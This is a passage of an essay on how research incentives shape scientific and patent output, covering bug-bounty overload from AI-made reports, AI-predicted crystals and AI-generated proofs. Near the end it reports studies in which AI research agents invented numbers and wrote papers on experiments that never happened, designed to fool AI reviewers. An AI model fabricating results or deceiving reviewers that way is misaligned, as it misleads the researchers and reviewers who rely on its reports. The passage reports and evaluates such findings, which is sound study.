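To get around the noise in their measure of racing, they compared human proteins with other proteins. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, probably because they matter more for medicine. They assumed that this competition is the only reason the structures of human proteins differ in quality from the rest. By this method, the effect on quality is almost 400 times as large as in the direct comparison, while the effect on speed is only 12 times as large. Noise should shrink both effects by about the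 same factor, so it can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps the teams in close races are unusually good, which hides the harm from hurrying. Or perhaps human proteins get worse structures for reasons unrelated to racing, although by the available measures they are slightly less complex than other proteins.

A survey experiment avoids these problems, but it relies on what people say they would do. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, either that a rival was almost certainly working on it or that there was probably none. Among the 309 who answered, those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months and the others in 17. Those with a rival also planned 3.4% fewer quality checks overall, and 5% to 10% less substantial work such as repeating the main experiment. When more than 8,000 scientists from structural biology and other fields answered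 the same questions, competition reduced the planned checks in most fields. Only about a tenth of those contacted in structural biology replied, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

There is strong evidence that competition makes scientists hurry, and good but less consistent evidence that it lowers the quality of their work. The distortion is that the structures, though real, are each less accurate than they could have been.

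### What the hurry costs

Whether rushed work does harm depends on how easily others can improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of birds. If he had hurried and covered only 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. Improving a protein structure, however, usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. If one scientist rushes a structure in six months and another then spends a year doing it properly, together they have spent a year and a half on something the first could have done in a year.

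Drug design requires quite precise structures, and around 35% of those from ordinary laboratories are less detailed than one guideline recommends for this purpose. Later work closes about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing, but the best version of a structure appears an average of 4.1 years after the first.

To estimate the cost, they counted repeated structures in the database and multiplied by the cost of solving one, which they put at about $120,000. The total since 1971 is between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, depending on what counts as a repeat and what a structure costs. The upper figure counts every repeat as a result of racing, but scientists would surely have redone some structures anyway, as instruments improved or they needed the protein in a different state. The estimate leaves out the harm from drugs that came late and the benefit of having a rough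 structure a few months earlier, which could be large in an epidemic.

Some journals now give scientists a grace period in which a rival's publication doesn't count against their own paper. This reduces the reward for being first and gives more credit to the second team, whose work also confirms the result. Hill and Stein discuss a stronger remedy, letting the first team that successfully starts a project finish it without competition. That would remove the reason to hurry, but it would also give up the variety of methods Strevens valued and let a slow team hold up everyone else.

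### Australia's payment per paper

Counting papers is easier than finding out who was first. LabOnline's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* reports that in 1995 the Australian government began to distribute part of its research money to universities by a formula that included their number of publications, and that each new paper was worth between $761 and $1,061 to a university over the next five years. The formula took little account of whether anyone read the papers.

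The most influential study of the results, Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reported that Australia's share of papers in a large international index had risen by 25% in a decade. Between 1988 and 1993, the country fell from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries in how often other papers cited its work. The largest increase in papers was in lower-impact journals, according to *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016). This looks like a clear case of dilution, and it became a standard warning against paying for papers.

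But Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year the formula started according to Schneider and colleagues, and two years before the date LabOnline gives. The formula can't have caused that fall, because researchers hadn't yet had time to respond to it. It could have contributed only to the further growth Butler later found in the gap between Australia and the ninth-placed country.

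van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia increased both its share of papers and their quality after it introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding Butler's decline when they reconstructed her data. In their view, if such funding affects quality at all, it improves it.

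In the debate that followed, Martin (2017), in *When social scientists disagree*, compares the two conclusions and asks why they differ so much. They may differ partly because a long series includes years after the rules had changed. Crisp (2016), an Australian blogger, notes that a later national evaluation added a modest payment for quality, after which researchers published more in highly ranked journals. If quality rose because of that payment, the rise is weak evidence about the effect of rewarding publication counts alone.

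Average quality is also a poor guide to harm. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers with 10 citations each, then adds 25 weaker papers with 4 citations each. The average falls from 10 to 8.8, but total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,100, and the only loss is the time spent on the extra papers. If scientists instead produced those 25 papers by neglecting their best work, the average would also fall, and the total might fall too. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the scientists would otherwise have done.

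In 2005 Norway introduced a formula that gave more points for publications in more prestigious outlets, and Schneider and colleagues argued that it avoided the Australian decline. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?*, by van den Besselaar and Sandström, objects that the evidence in their article doesn't support this conclusion, and Schneider and colleagues published a reply. Even without that dispute, comparing two countries with different formulas a decade apart gives only weak evidence about the formulas' effects. A smaller study of three Australian universities, described in Campus Morning Mail's *Ranking on research output*, found that they published more without moving to less prestigious journals.

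The Australian case shows at most that researchers published more when papers earned money. Growth in staff and student numbers, or changes in which journals the index covered, could also explain some of the increase. The evidence for dilution is disputed, and none of these studies measures whether researchers shifted effort away from applying research. Crisp reports that new recommendations would end block funding based on publications.

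### Cash for authors

A formula like Australia's pays the university, and the researcher may receive none of the money. Other schemes pay the author directly. Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan (2011), in *Changing Incentives to Publish*, compared the incentives countries had introduced with how their scientists' submissions to the journal *Science* fared. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not with more accepted papers. Career incentives, such as tying promotion to publications, were associated with better results.

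A bonus for acceptance should encourage people to try a top journal even when they have little chance of success. If the bonus is $40,000 and the chance is 1%, trying the top journal first is worth an average of $400 to an author who would otherwise go straight to a suitable journal. Most of the work created by a hopeless submission falls on editors and reviewers, who could have spent the time checking better papers. The extra effort went into competing for credit rather than into research. Still, countries tend to introduce bonuses while they are expanding their universities, and expansion alone would bring more submissions from less experienced authors.

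China used cash bonuses more than any other large country. Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or Impoverish*, collected the reward policies of 100 Chinese universities and found payments from $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000, several times a typical professor's annual salary. The amounts usually depended on the journal, not on how others later used the result.

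In February 2020, the Chinese ministries of education and of science banned universities from paying cash rewards for individual papers and discouraged them from using paper counts in hiring and promotion. Evaluators were to read a small number of representative works instead. The pandemic began at the same time and changed both what scientists studied and how quickly journals published it, so a simple comparison of papers before and after 2020 can't isolate the effect of the ban.

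Some of the papers were fraudulent. In 2024 *Nature* reported more than 17,000 retraction notices since the start of 2021 for papers with Chinese co-authors. Many of these papers seem to have come from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. The retractions don't prove that cash bonuses caused the fraud, since many of the papers appeared after the ban and hospital doctors often needed publications for promotion. Promotion based on publication counts can encourage fabrication just as cash can. Retractions also depend on how closely journals check papers, so a country can have more of them because its papers get more scrutiny.

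### China's patent subsidies

Patents are supposed to reward use. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right that is worth money only if someone wants the invention, and the owner has to pay fees to get and keep the patent. A useless patent therefore normally costs its owner money. Chinese local governments changed this by paying for the patent itself.

Shanghai introduced the first patent subsidy in 1999, and by 2007 almost every province had one, according to a 2012 study by Li Xibao. Many schemes refunded the application fees, and some paid more than the fees. An applicant who spent 3,000 yuan and received 5,000 in subsidies would make 2,000 yuan even if nobody ever used the invention. Applications for invention patents, the kind that examiners check for novelty, rose from about 52,000 in 2000 to 1.5 million in 2018.

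Most of this growth had other causes. Chinese firms spent far more on research, foreign firms sought protection in a larger market, and companies could use patents to qualify for lower taxes. *Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015) estimated that subsidies raised the number of patents by more than 30%. It also found that patents were still related to firms' research spending, so the count still had some meaning. But payments that depended on getting a patent encouraged applicants to make narrower claims, which examiners are more likely to approve.

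In *Patent Subsidy and Patent Filing in China*, Lei, Sun and Wright (2012) compared Zhangjiagang, a city that raised its patent subsidy in 2006, with neighbouring cities. Applications increased, but each contained fewer claims, which suggests that applicants were splitting inventions into several patents. Because the neighbours shared much of the same economy, this comparison is better evidence than the national totals that the subsidy diluted patents.

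Some applicants also appear to have made up inventions. In 2021 the Chinese patent office reported more than 800,000 applications that it considered abnormal, a category that includes copied inventions, made-up inventions, and inventions split across several applications without good reason. Applicants withdrew most of the applications the office questioned. Because the category is broad, the figure doesn't show how many applications had no real invention behind them.

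The effect of rewarding patents regardless of use is clearest at universities. In the patent office's survey for 2022, firms reported using 48.1% of their invention patents to make products, while universities reported 3.9%. Academics could use a patent to earn subsidies, finish a funded project or improve their chances of promotion, even if nobody bought it.

A low rate of use also has innocent explanations. Universities don't run factories, their inventions are often at an early stage, and firms may overreport their own use. Universities elsewhere also fail to license many of their patents. The survey doesn't show whether the unused inventions were good ones that nobody developed, which would suggest diverted effort, or weak ones that nobody should have developed. The remedies differ, since money for development would help only with the good ones.

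The Chinese government has since withdrawn much of the reward. In 2020 it told universities to stop paying for patent applications and grants and to reward transferring inventions to industry instead. In January 2021, the patent office ordered local governments to end all subsidies for applications by the middle of that year. Subsidies for granted patents could cover at most half of the official fees and had to end by 2025.

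Grants of utility models, a cheaper kind of patent that received little examination, fell from about 3.1 million in 2021 to 2.1 million in 2023. Applications for invention patents kept growing, from about 1.59 million to 1.68 million. This is roughly what we would expect if subsidies had mainly attracted cheap patents. But the office also tightened its examination of utility models and pursued abnormal applications in those years, so the end of the subsidies may explain only part of the fall.

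Official targets also changed. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 aimed for 12 "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people, and the patent office reported 15.3 by mid-2025. A patent qualifies if, for example, its owner has kept it in force for more than ten years or obtained a counterpart abroad. Both cost money, which suggests somebody thinks the invention is worth paying for. But a patent also qualifies if it belongs to one of several industries the government considers strategic, whether or not anyone uses it.

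## When AI makes finding cheaper than checking and using

The priority rule, publication bonuses and patent subsidies all raised the reward for a discovery. AI can increase the number of discoveries without a higher reward, by making them cheaper to produce. In the one-agent model, the agent keeps searching until the cost of one more find equals the reward for it. With the costs in that model's example, cutting the cost of finding to a quarter quadruples the number of finds, while the people who check and use them have no more hours than before.

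### More reports than anyone can handle

Suppose the volunteers who maintain a program have 40 hours a week to handle reports of flaws. Checking a report takes 2 hours, and one report in five describes a real flaw, which takes 10 hours to repair, so a report takes 4 hours on average. At first, the volunteers receive 8 reports a week. Then AI makes flaws easier to find, and they receive 32.

| Per week | Before | After |
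|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 8 | 32 |
| Real flaws among them | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Hours of work needed | 32 | 128 |
| Reports dealt with | 8 | 10 |
| Flaws repaired | 1.6 | 2 |
| Reports added to the backlog | 0 | 22 |

People now find four times as many real flaws, but the volunteers repair only 25% more. After a year, 1,144 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two years. If the volunteers check as many reports as they can before repairing anything, they confirm four flaws a week and repair none. Once there is a backlog, another 20 hours of volunteer time leads to one more repair, while another 20 reports don't lead to any.

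In the model by You and colleagues, verification pressure is the work needed to check all claims divided by the work reviewers can do. If we count repairs as well, the pressure in this example rises from 0.8 to 3.2. Reviewers in the model check everything when the pressure is at most 1. Above that, they check a share equal to 1 divided by the pressure, which is 31% at a pressure of 3.2. The smaller this share, the stronger the incentive to polish a claim instead of doing honest work.

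### Paying for flaws but not repairs

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report security flaws in a company's or project's software. The finder usually gets the money, even though the maintainers fix the flaw. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund which software companies have financed since 2012, had awarded more than $1.5 million by spring 2026. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, 80% of the payouts were for discoveries and 20% supported repairs.

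One of the best-documented bug bounties was run by curl, a free program for transferring data that is used in phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures for the bounty's first five and a half years, from 2019 to 2024. Of 477 reports, about 15% described real security flaws, 19% described ordinary bugs and 65% described neither. Rewards ranged from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Stenberg (2026) reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws by the time it ended.

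In 2025, the share of curl's security reports that described real flaws fell below 5%. Many of the false ones were "AI slop", long and convincing descriptions of problems that didn't exist. A report with a 5% chance of earning $500 is worth $25 on average. Few people would spend a day writing one for that, but with a language model it takes minutes. Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At one real flaw in 20 reports, that comes to between 30 and 240 hours per flaw, about three times as much as before.

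The project tried other remedies first. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open new accounts the next day. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve submissions that week through HackerOne, which hosted the bounty, and none was a confirmed flaw. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

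Stenberg suspects that money was a big part of the problem. But HackerOne's figures showed that reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly over the same year. Cheap AI and a reward evidently don't always produce a flood of reports, and Stenberg doesn't know why curl suffered more.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne, which runs it, said that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and repairing them. Node.js then had to pause its own rewards, which the Internet Bug Bounty had funded, according to its post *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that Google stopped accepting AI reports in March. GitHub's *Raising the bar* describes more legitimate reports, but also a sharp increase in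 reports that show no real security impact. Bounty platforms have introduced stricter vetting and AI filters, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

### From false reports to true ones

Fewer reports reached curl just after the bounty ended, but the project had also moved its reporting to another website, so Stenberg drew no firm conclusion in his weekly email of 12 February 2026. In March, curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) puts the share of reports that identify real flaws at 15% to 16%, as high as before the AI slop. Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend.

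In *curl up 2026 summary*, written in late May, Stenberg (2026) expected curl to publish at least 60 confirmed flaws that year, more than two-thirds as many as it had published in the nearly seven years when it paid for them. Ending the bounty may have deterred people who made up problems, but better AI models probably explain much of the improvement in reports, since other projects saw it too. If searching takes almost no effort, people may report flaws for the credit, or just to help. A project that already pays nothing can't control the number of reports by cutting the reward.

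The reports diverted the maintainers from other work. In May, curl received more than one report a day, and 18 within 24 hours on a public holiday. Stenberg writes that he spent almost all his days on them and that his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time. In June he apologised to other developers for merging so few of their changes, and in his weekly email of 5 June he blamed the load of security reports.

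The project then refused all reports of flaws throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the maintainers rested, reviewed new features and filled gaps in the documentation. When the pause ended, he knew of no harm from it but couldn't yet rule it out.

The problems being reported are also becoming less important. In November, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sent curl 45 supposed security flaws that its automated scanner had found. The maintainers judged that five were real security flaws, all minor, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that AI tends to find problems no user has ever run into. These are diluted discoveries, true but of little use. But an Anthropic employee had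 earlier used the scanner to find one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, so a project that ignored all such reports would also miss important ones.

The curl project can't easily ignore minor flaws either. If it refuses to list a real flaw in CVE, the public register of software flaws, the finder can appeal and somebody else will list it. Since 26 October 2026, curl has therefore asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. This gives attackers a little longer to exploit them, a risk Stenberg accepts only for flaws that aren't serious.

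### Thousands of flaws awaiting repair

In a much larger search, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged over 90% to be real, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Most of the delay came after this checking. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated it in November.

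| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of disclosed flaws that maintainers had repaired rose from 6% to 12%, but the number not known to be repaired tripled. Some of these flaws were only recently disclosed, and Anthropic may not hear about every repair. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it odd that almost nothing had been repaired by June and criticised the company for withholding details.

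Findings also wait at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company, counted that only 9.8% of the project's findings had reached a maintainer after five months. In a passage quoted in skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to assess and report flaws and to design and distribute fixes.

Users of the software face a third queue. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details to flaw reports to help organisations decide what to repair first. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the database now adds details only for the riskiest flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Much of the growth in submissions came before AI was good at finding flaws.

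Unlike an unread scientific paper, which wastes only the effort that went into it, an unrepaired software flaw can do damage, because attackers with the same tools may also find it. Anthropic also publishes the details of a flaw once the maintainers' deadline has passed. So finding more flaws can leave users worse off if maintainers can't repair them in time.

### The 2.2 million crystals

In materials science, a prediction takes seconds of computing, but making the material can take weeks. In November 2023, Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. The system proposed candidates and calculated their energy. A crystal counted as stable if it wouldn't release energy by breaking up into other materials. All 2.2 million passed this test against the materials already known, but only about 381,000 still passed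 when also compared with the other new crystals. DeepMind described the discovery as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were predictable variations on known materials. More than 18,000 contained promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements so scarce that the compounds could hardly have a practical use. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the entries should be called proposed compounds rather than materials, because nobody had shown that they did anything. A DeepMind spokesperson told the news site 404 Media that the company stood by all its claims and that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted materials.

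When the paper appeared, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This is good evidence that the predictions can be right, but those laboratories had chosen their materials without the list, so it doesn't show that the list helped anyone.

In another test, an automated laboratory at Berkeley spent 17 days in 2023 trying to make 58 predicted compounds and reported success with 41. At that rate, one such laboratory would need over 400 years to make all 381,000. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. About two-thirds of its apparent successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The automated analysis had missed this, so automation made the checking faster but less reliable.

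The Materials Project, a public database, has also added thousands of the predictions after further calculations, and other groups use such data to train new models. This helps the search for materials, but it isn't yet a better battery or solar cell. As in the earlier medical example, the predictions have value if they change which materials chemists try and some of those turn out better than what the chemists would have tried anyway.

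### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have an unusually good way to make checking easier. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a person or an AI spells out an argument in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. People then only have to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

In summer 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results whose arguments came entirely from an AI system, with proofs in Lean. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, someone checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. It also notes that AI agents had reviewed the work and peer review had yet to begin. In May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, the company sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote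 a 19-page companion paper.

OpenAI said that each of the ten results cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) remarks that it did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If it failed on nine problems for every one it solved, each result cost up to $20,000 including the failures, which would still be very little for a new theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from a then-unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians face the same problem with those others as curl's maintainers, because each manuscript may be right but takes a long time to check.

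For the others, correctness is no longer the main difficulty. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a theorem is interesting or whether its method would work elsewhere. If a mathematician needed two weeks to understand each manuscript, all 722 would take 28 years. OpenAI said it hoped mathematicians would put its earlier ten results in context and develop their ideas. The effort this requires has not fallen as fast as the effort of producing proofs.

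### How authors and reviewers can get stuck

Most research can't be checked automatically, as Lean checks proofs, so reviewers have to judge it. The conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* models what may happen when AI makes papers easier to write and reviewers have more to read.

Authors in the model choose between acceptance-oriented papers, which they design to please reviewers, and exploratory papers, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between careful and superficial review. A published paper is worth 1 to its author. The other numbers are also illustrative:

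| | Acceptance-oriented paper | Exploratory paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the author | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Chance of acceptance after careful review | 45% | 65% |
| Chance of acceptance after superficial review | 65% | 45% |
| Author's gain if all reviews are careful | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Author's gain if all reviews are superficial | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Authors do better with exploratory papers as long as fewer than 25% of reviews are superficial. Papers written to get accepted add to reviewers' workload, so superficial review saves more time as such papers spread. Once more than half of authors write them, reviewers do better by reviewing superficially.

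The model therefore has two stable states. In one, all authors explore and all reviewers check carefully. In the other, all authors write to get accepted and all reviewers check superficially. Nobody has a reason to leave the second state on their own, because an author who starts exploring will meet superficial reviewers, and a reviewer who starts checking carefully will face a heavy workload for little reward.

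If both shares start below their thresholds, the field moves to the careful state, and if both start above, it moves to the superficial one. If only one starts above, a boundary separates the starting points that lead to each state. For example, if 60% of authors write acceptance-oriented papers but only 10% of reviews are superficial, authors have a reason to go back to exploring, while reviewers have a reason to stop checking. The outcome can then depend on which group changes faster. Of 1,681 starting points, 532 led to the careful state in the main version of the model, and 642 did when reviewers adapted four times as fast.

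Both states accept 65% of submissions, so counting papers wouldn't show which one a field is in. If an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 60% as much to science as an exploratory one, the value per submission is 0.65 in the careful state and 0.39 in the superficial state. But if acceptance-oriented papers were worth 20% more than exploratory ones, the superficial state would be better, even though authors and reviewers would behave the same way.

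Organisers can change the outcome by paying for audits, which are additional careful reviews that decide whether some of the papers get in. With these numbers, audits are sure to rescue a field only if they cover more than 75% of submissions, though fewer may still keep a healthy field from declining. A reward for careful reviewing also works if it is worth more than 0.2 to the reviewer. The reward can end once the field has crossed the boundary, because authors and reviewers then have reason to continue without it.

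Keeping authors exploring is harder when AI makes acceptance-oriented papers easier to write. If AI halved the effort for such a paper to 0.05, authors would switch to writing them once 12.5% of reviews were superficial, so audits would have to cover more than 87.5% of reviews to prevent the switch. If AI instead let an author write two of them in place of one exploratory paper, the author would earn 0.70 rather than 0.45 even when every review was careful, so better reviewing alone could not keep authors exploring.

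The model shows that a field can get stuck if each group's shortcuts make the other's more attractive. Whether this is happening depends on how much extra work such papers cause and how much better they do under superficial review, and nobody has yet measured either well. None of the model's figures comes from a real conference, so they don't show that an organiser should audit 75% of papers.

A simpler formula from You and colleagues shows how well review scores reflect what papers are worth. If reviewers properly check a share q of papers, the correlation between score and value is

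1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

where r is the variance of superficial judgments' errors divided by the variance in the papers' true value. If reviewers check the 31% from the earlier example and r is 1, the correlation is 0.82. In a mature field, where papers differ less in value, r might be 4, and the correlation falls to 0.59. Reviewers would need to check more papers in such a field to choose equally well.

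### What tests of automated papers have found

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also collects measurements of automated research. In 2025, Beel and colleagues tested the AI Scientist, an early system from the company Sakana. Five of its 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also presented established techniques as new. Later systems write much better code, so these error rates are probably out of date, but errors may have become harder to see. Luo and colleagues audited two research systems in 2026 and found problems, such as results selected after the fact, that were largely not visible in the finished papers.

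In the BadScientist study, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers noted integrity concerns but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. The agents wrote the papers to fool the reviewers, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens at a conference.

AI reviewers may also put too little weight on novelty. In a 2026 study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, Machado found that human evaluators were more likely to select proposals that people rated as novel, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was not. Boudreau's experiment showed that human reviewers have their own bias against highly novel work, so how AI compares with them may depend on the field and the task.

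### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Hao, Xu, Li and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, used a language model to identify research that relied on AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

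Across science as a whole, however, AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues mapped papers so that similar ones were close together, and found that samples of AI papers covered 4.6% less of the map than samples of other papers. Scientists who cited the same AI paper also engaged 22% less with each other's work. Hao and colleagues conclude that AI draws researchers to topics with plenty of data and helps to automate established fields more than to open new ones.

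The individual advantages may partly reflect who uses AI, since ambitious scientists at well-equipped universities probably adopt new tools first. This is less of a problem for the finding that the range of topics narrowed, but AI might have spread fastest in fields that were already concentrated. The 4.6% drop is small, and it could even be worthwhile if the topics with the most data were also the most useful. Most of the papers predate systems that can write a whole paper, so the study measures the effect of AI as a research tool. Fully automated research may have a different effect.

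### When AI also checks and repairs

AI can also reduce the time needed for checking and repair. If it cut all the volunteers' work in the opening example to a quarter too, 32 reports would take 32 hours and there would be no backlog. A smaller reduction might not be enough, because the average time per report would have to fall from 4 hours to 1.25 for the volunteers to keep up.

Some of the best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied repairs for 11. Their success rates at finding and repairing flaws had both more than doubled since the semifinal. But a contest can test repairs automatically,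 while the maintainers of a real program also have to decide whether a repair fits the rest of the code and whether they want to look after it for years.

At curl, AI has helped to prevent, check and fix bugs as well as find them. Over eight to ten months, AI scanners led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. AI tools also now review proposed changes before the maintainers accept them, and Stenberg writes that without these tools the project would accept worse code. AI-written reports usually include a working demonstration of the problem, which makes them easier to check. Of the 41 real problems that Anthropic's scanner reported in November, the maintainers had dealt with about 30 by the time Stenberg described them. Some of the suggested fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

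In research, AI could check claims as well as make them. You et al. argue that it should run code, test evidence and look for errors rather than imitate reviewers' scores, because more scores don't check the claims. In Luo et al.'s audit, accuracy in detecting problems rose from 54% with only the finished paper to 82% with the code and records behind it. A conference that required authors to submit these records would therefore make checking easier for both people and AI.

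Large companies seem to have coped better than volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that Oracle was finding and repairing flaws several times faster than before, and that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many repairs as usual. These are partners' results reported by the company that supplied the AI, but they make sense. A company that sells software loses customers if it leaves flaws unrepaired, so it has a reason to pay for repairs, and it can assign more staff to the work. Many companies that rely on curl pay nothing for its upkeep. During the July pause, only paying customers could still count on the maintainers' help with security, and no new company signed up.

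## Paying discoverers according to later use

If discoverers received part of what others gain from their work, they would have a reason to look for things people can use. In the one-agent model, the discoverer automatically had this reason because it was also the user. When the discoverer and the user are different people, someone has to decide who pays the discoverer, when and for what.

| Scheme | Who pays the discoverer | When | For what |
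|---|---|---|---|
| Patent licence | The firm that builds on the invention | On signing, or as sales come in | Permission to use the invention |
| Citation credit | Other researchers, whose citations employers and funders then reward | For years after publication | Mentions in later papers |
| Bucket brigade, in a learning program | The next rule in the chain | Each time the chain runs | Preparing the next rule's turn |
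| Priority review voucher | A drug company that buys the voucher | After approval | An approved drug |
| Advance market commitment | Donors | On delivery | Each dose |
| Antibiotic subscription | The health service | Every year | Keeping the drug available |

### A share of the next invention's profit

Green and Scotchmer (1995), in *On the Division of Profit in Sequential Innovation*, asked how an inventor could earn enough from the improvements that other firms make. Suppose a first invention costs 70 to develop and earns 40, but makes possible a second invention that costs 60 and earns 100. Together they cost 130 and earn 140, so a single firm would develop both. If a different firm makes the second invention, the first inventor needs at least 30 of that firm's profit to break even.

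Suppose the first inventor's patent also covers the second invention, so the second firm needs a licence. If the firms negotiate after the second has spent its 60, they have 100 to divide. An equal split gives the second firm 50, less than it spent, so it never starts. If they negotiate beforehand, they share the expected profit of 40 and get 20 each. The first inventor then receives 60 in total, which is still less than 70, so the first invention never happens.

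Green and Scotchmer conclude that the first inventor generally can't receive all the profit from later inventions. Patents should therefore last longer when different firms make successive inventions than when one firm makes them all. In the example, if income rises in proportion to patent length, making the patents about 11% longer is enough. The first invention then earns 44.4 directly and 25.6 from the licence, but customers pay the higher price for longer.

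This solution assumes that the two firms reach a deal. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) model a patent holder who may not know how valuable the follow-on product is, a problem Bessen and Maskin also raised. Suppose the product costs 80 to develop and is worth either 100 or 150. The follow-on firm would accept a licence fee of 20 in either case, but a fee of 70 only if the product is worth 150. The patent holder will ask for 70 if the higher value seems likely enough.

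Without a patent there is no fee, but if two rival firms both develop the product, both expect to lose money. Each firm therefore sometimes chooses not to develop it, and sometimes neither does.

| Chance that the product is worth 150 | Fee the patent holder asks | Product developed, with a patent | Product developed, without a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 100% | 71% |
| 60% | 70 | 60% | 85% |

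A patent can therefore help or block the next inventor, depending on what the patent holder believes. To see which happens in practice, Galasso and Schankerman studied patents that reached an American appeals court. A computer assigns judges to cases at random, so the two researchers could use differences in leniency between judges much as Sampat and Williams used differences between patent examiners. Later applicants must cite a relevant patent even after a court has struck it down, so citations can show the amount of follow-on work.

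Striking down a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new work rather than publicity from the trial. It was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, with no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. It came entirely from small firms building on patents that large firms owned. Data on new products confirmed the results for drugs and medical instruments.

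Licensing therefore seems to work in many industries and to break down mainly when a small firm needs permission from a large one. But the patents in the study already existed and were unusually valuable. Like the two gene studies, this one can't show whether the prospect of protection led to more first inventions.

### Credit from citations

Scientists rarely sell licences. Their reward for later use comes mostly from citations, which universities and funders count when they hire, promote and award grants. *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* (Gans, 2026) uses a simpler version of Carnehl and Schneider's model to examine which questions this reward leads researchers to choose.

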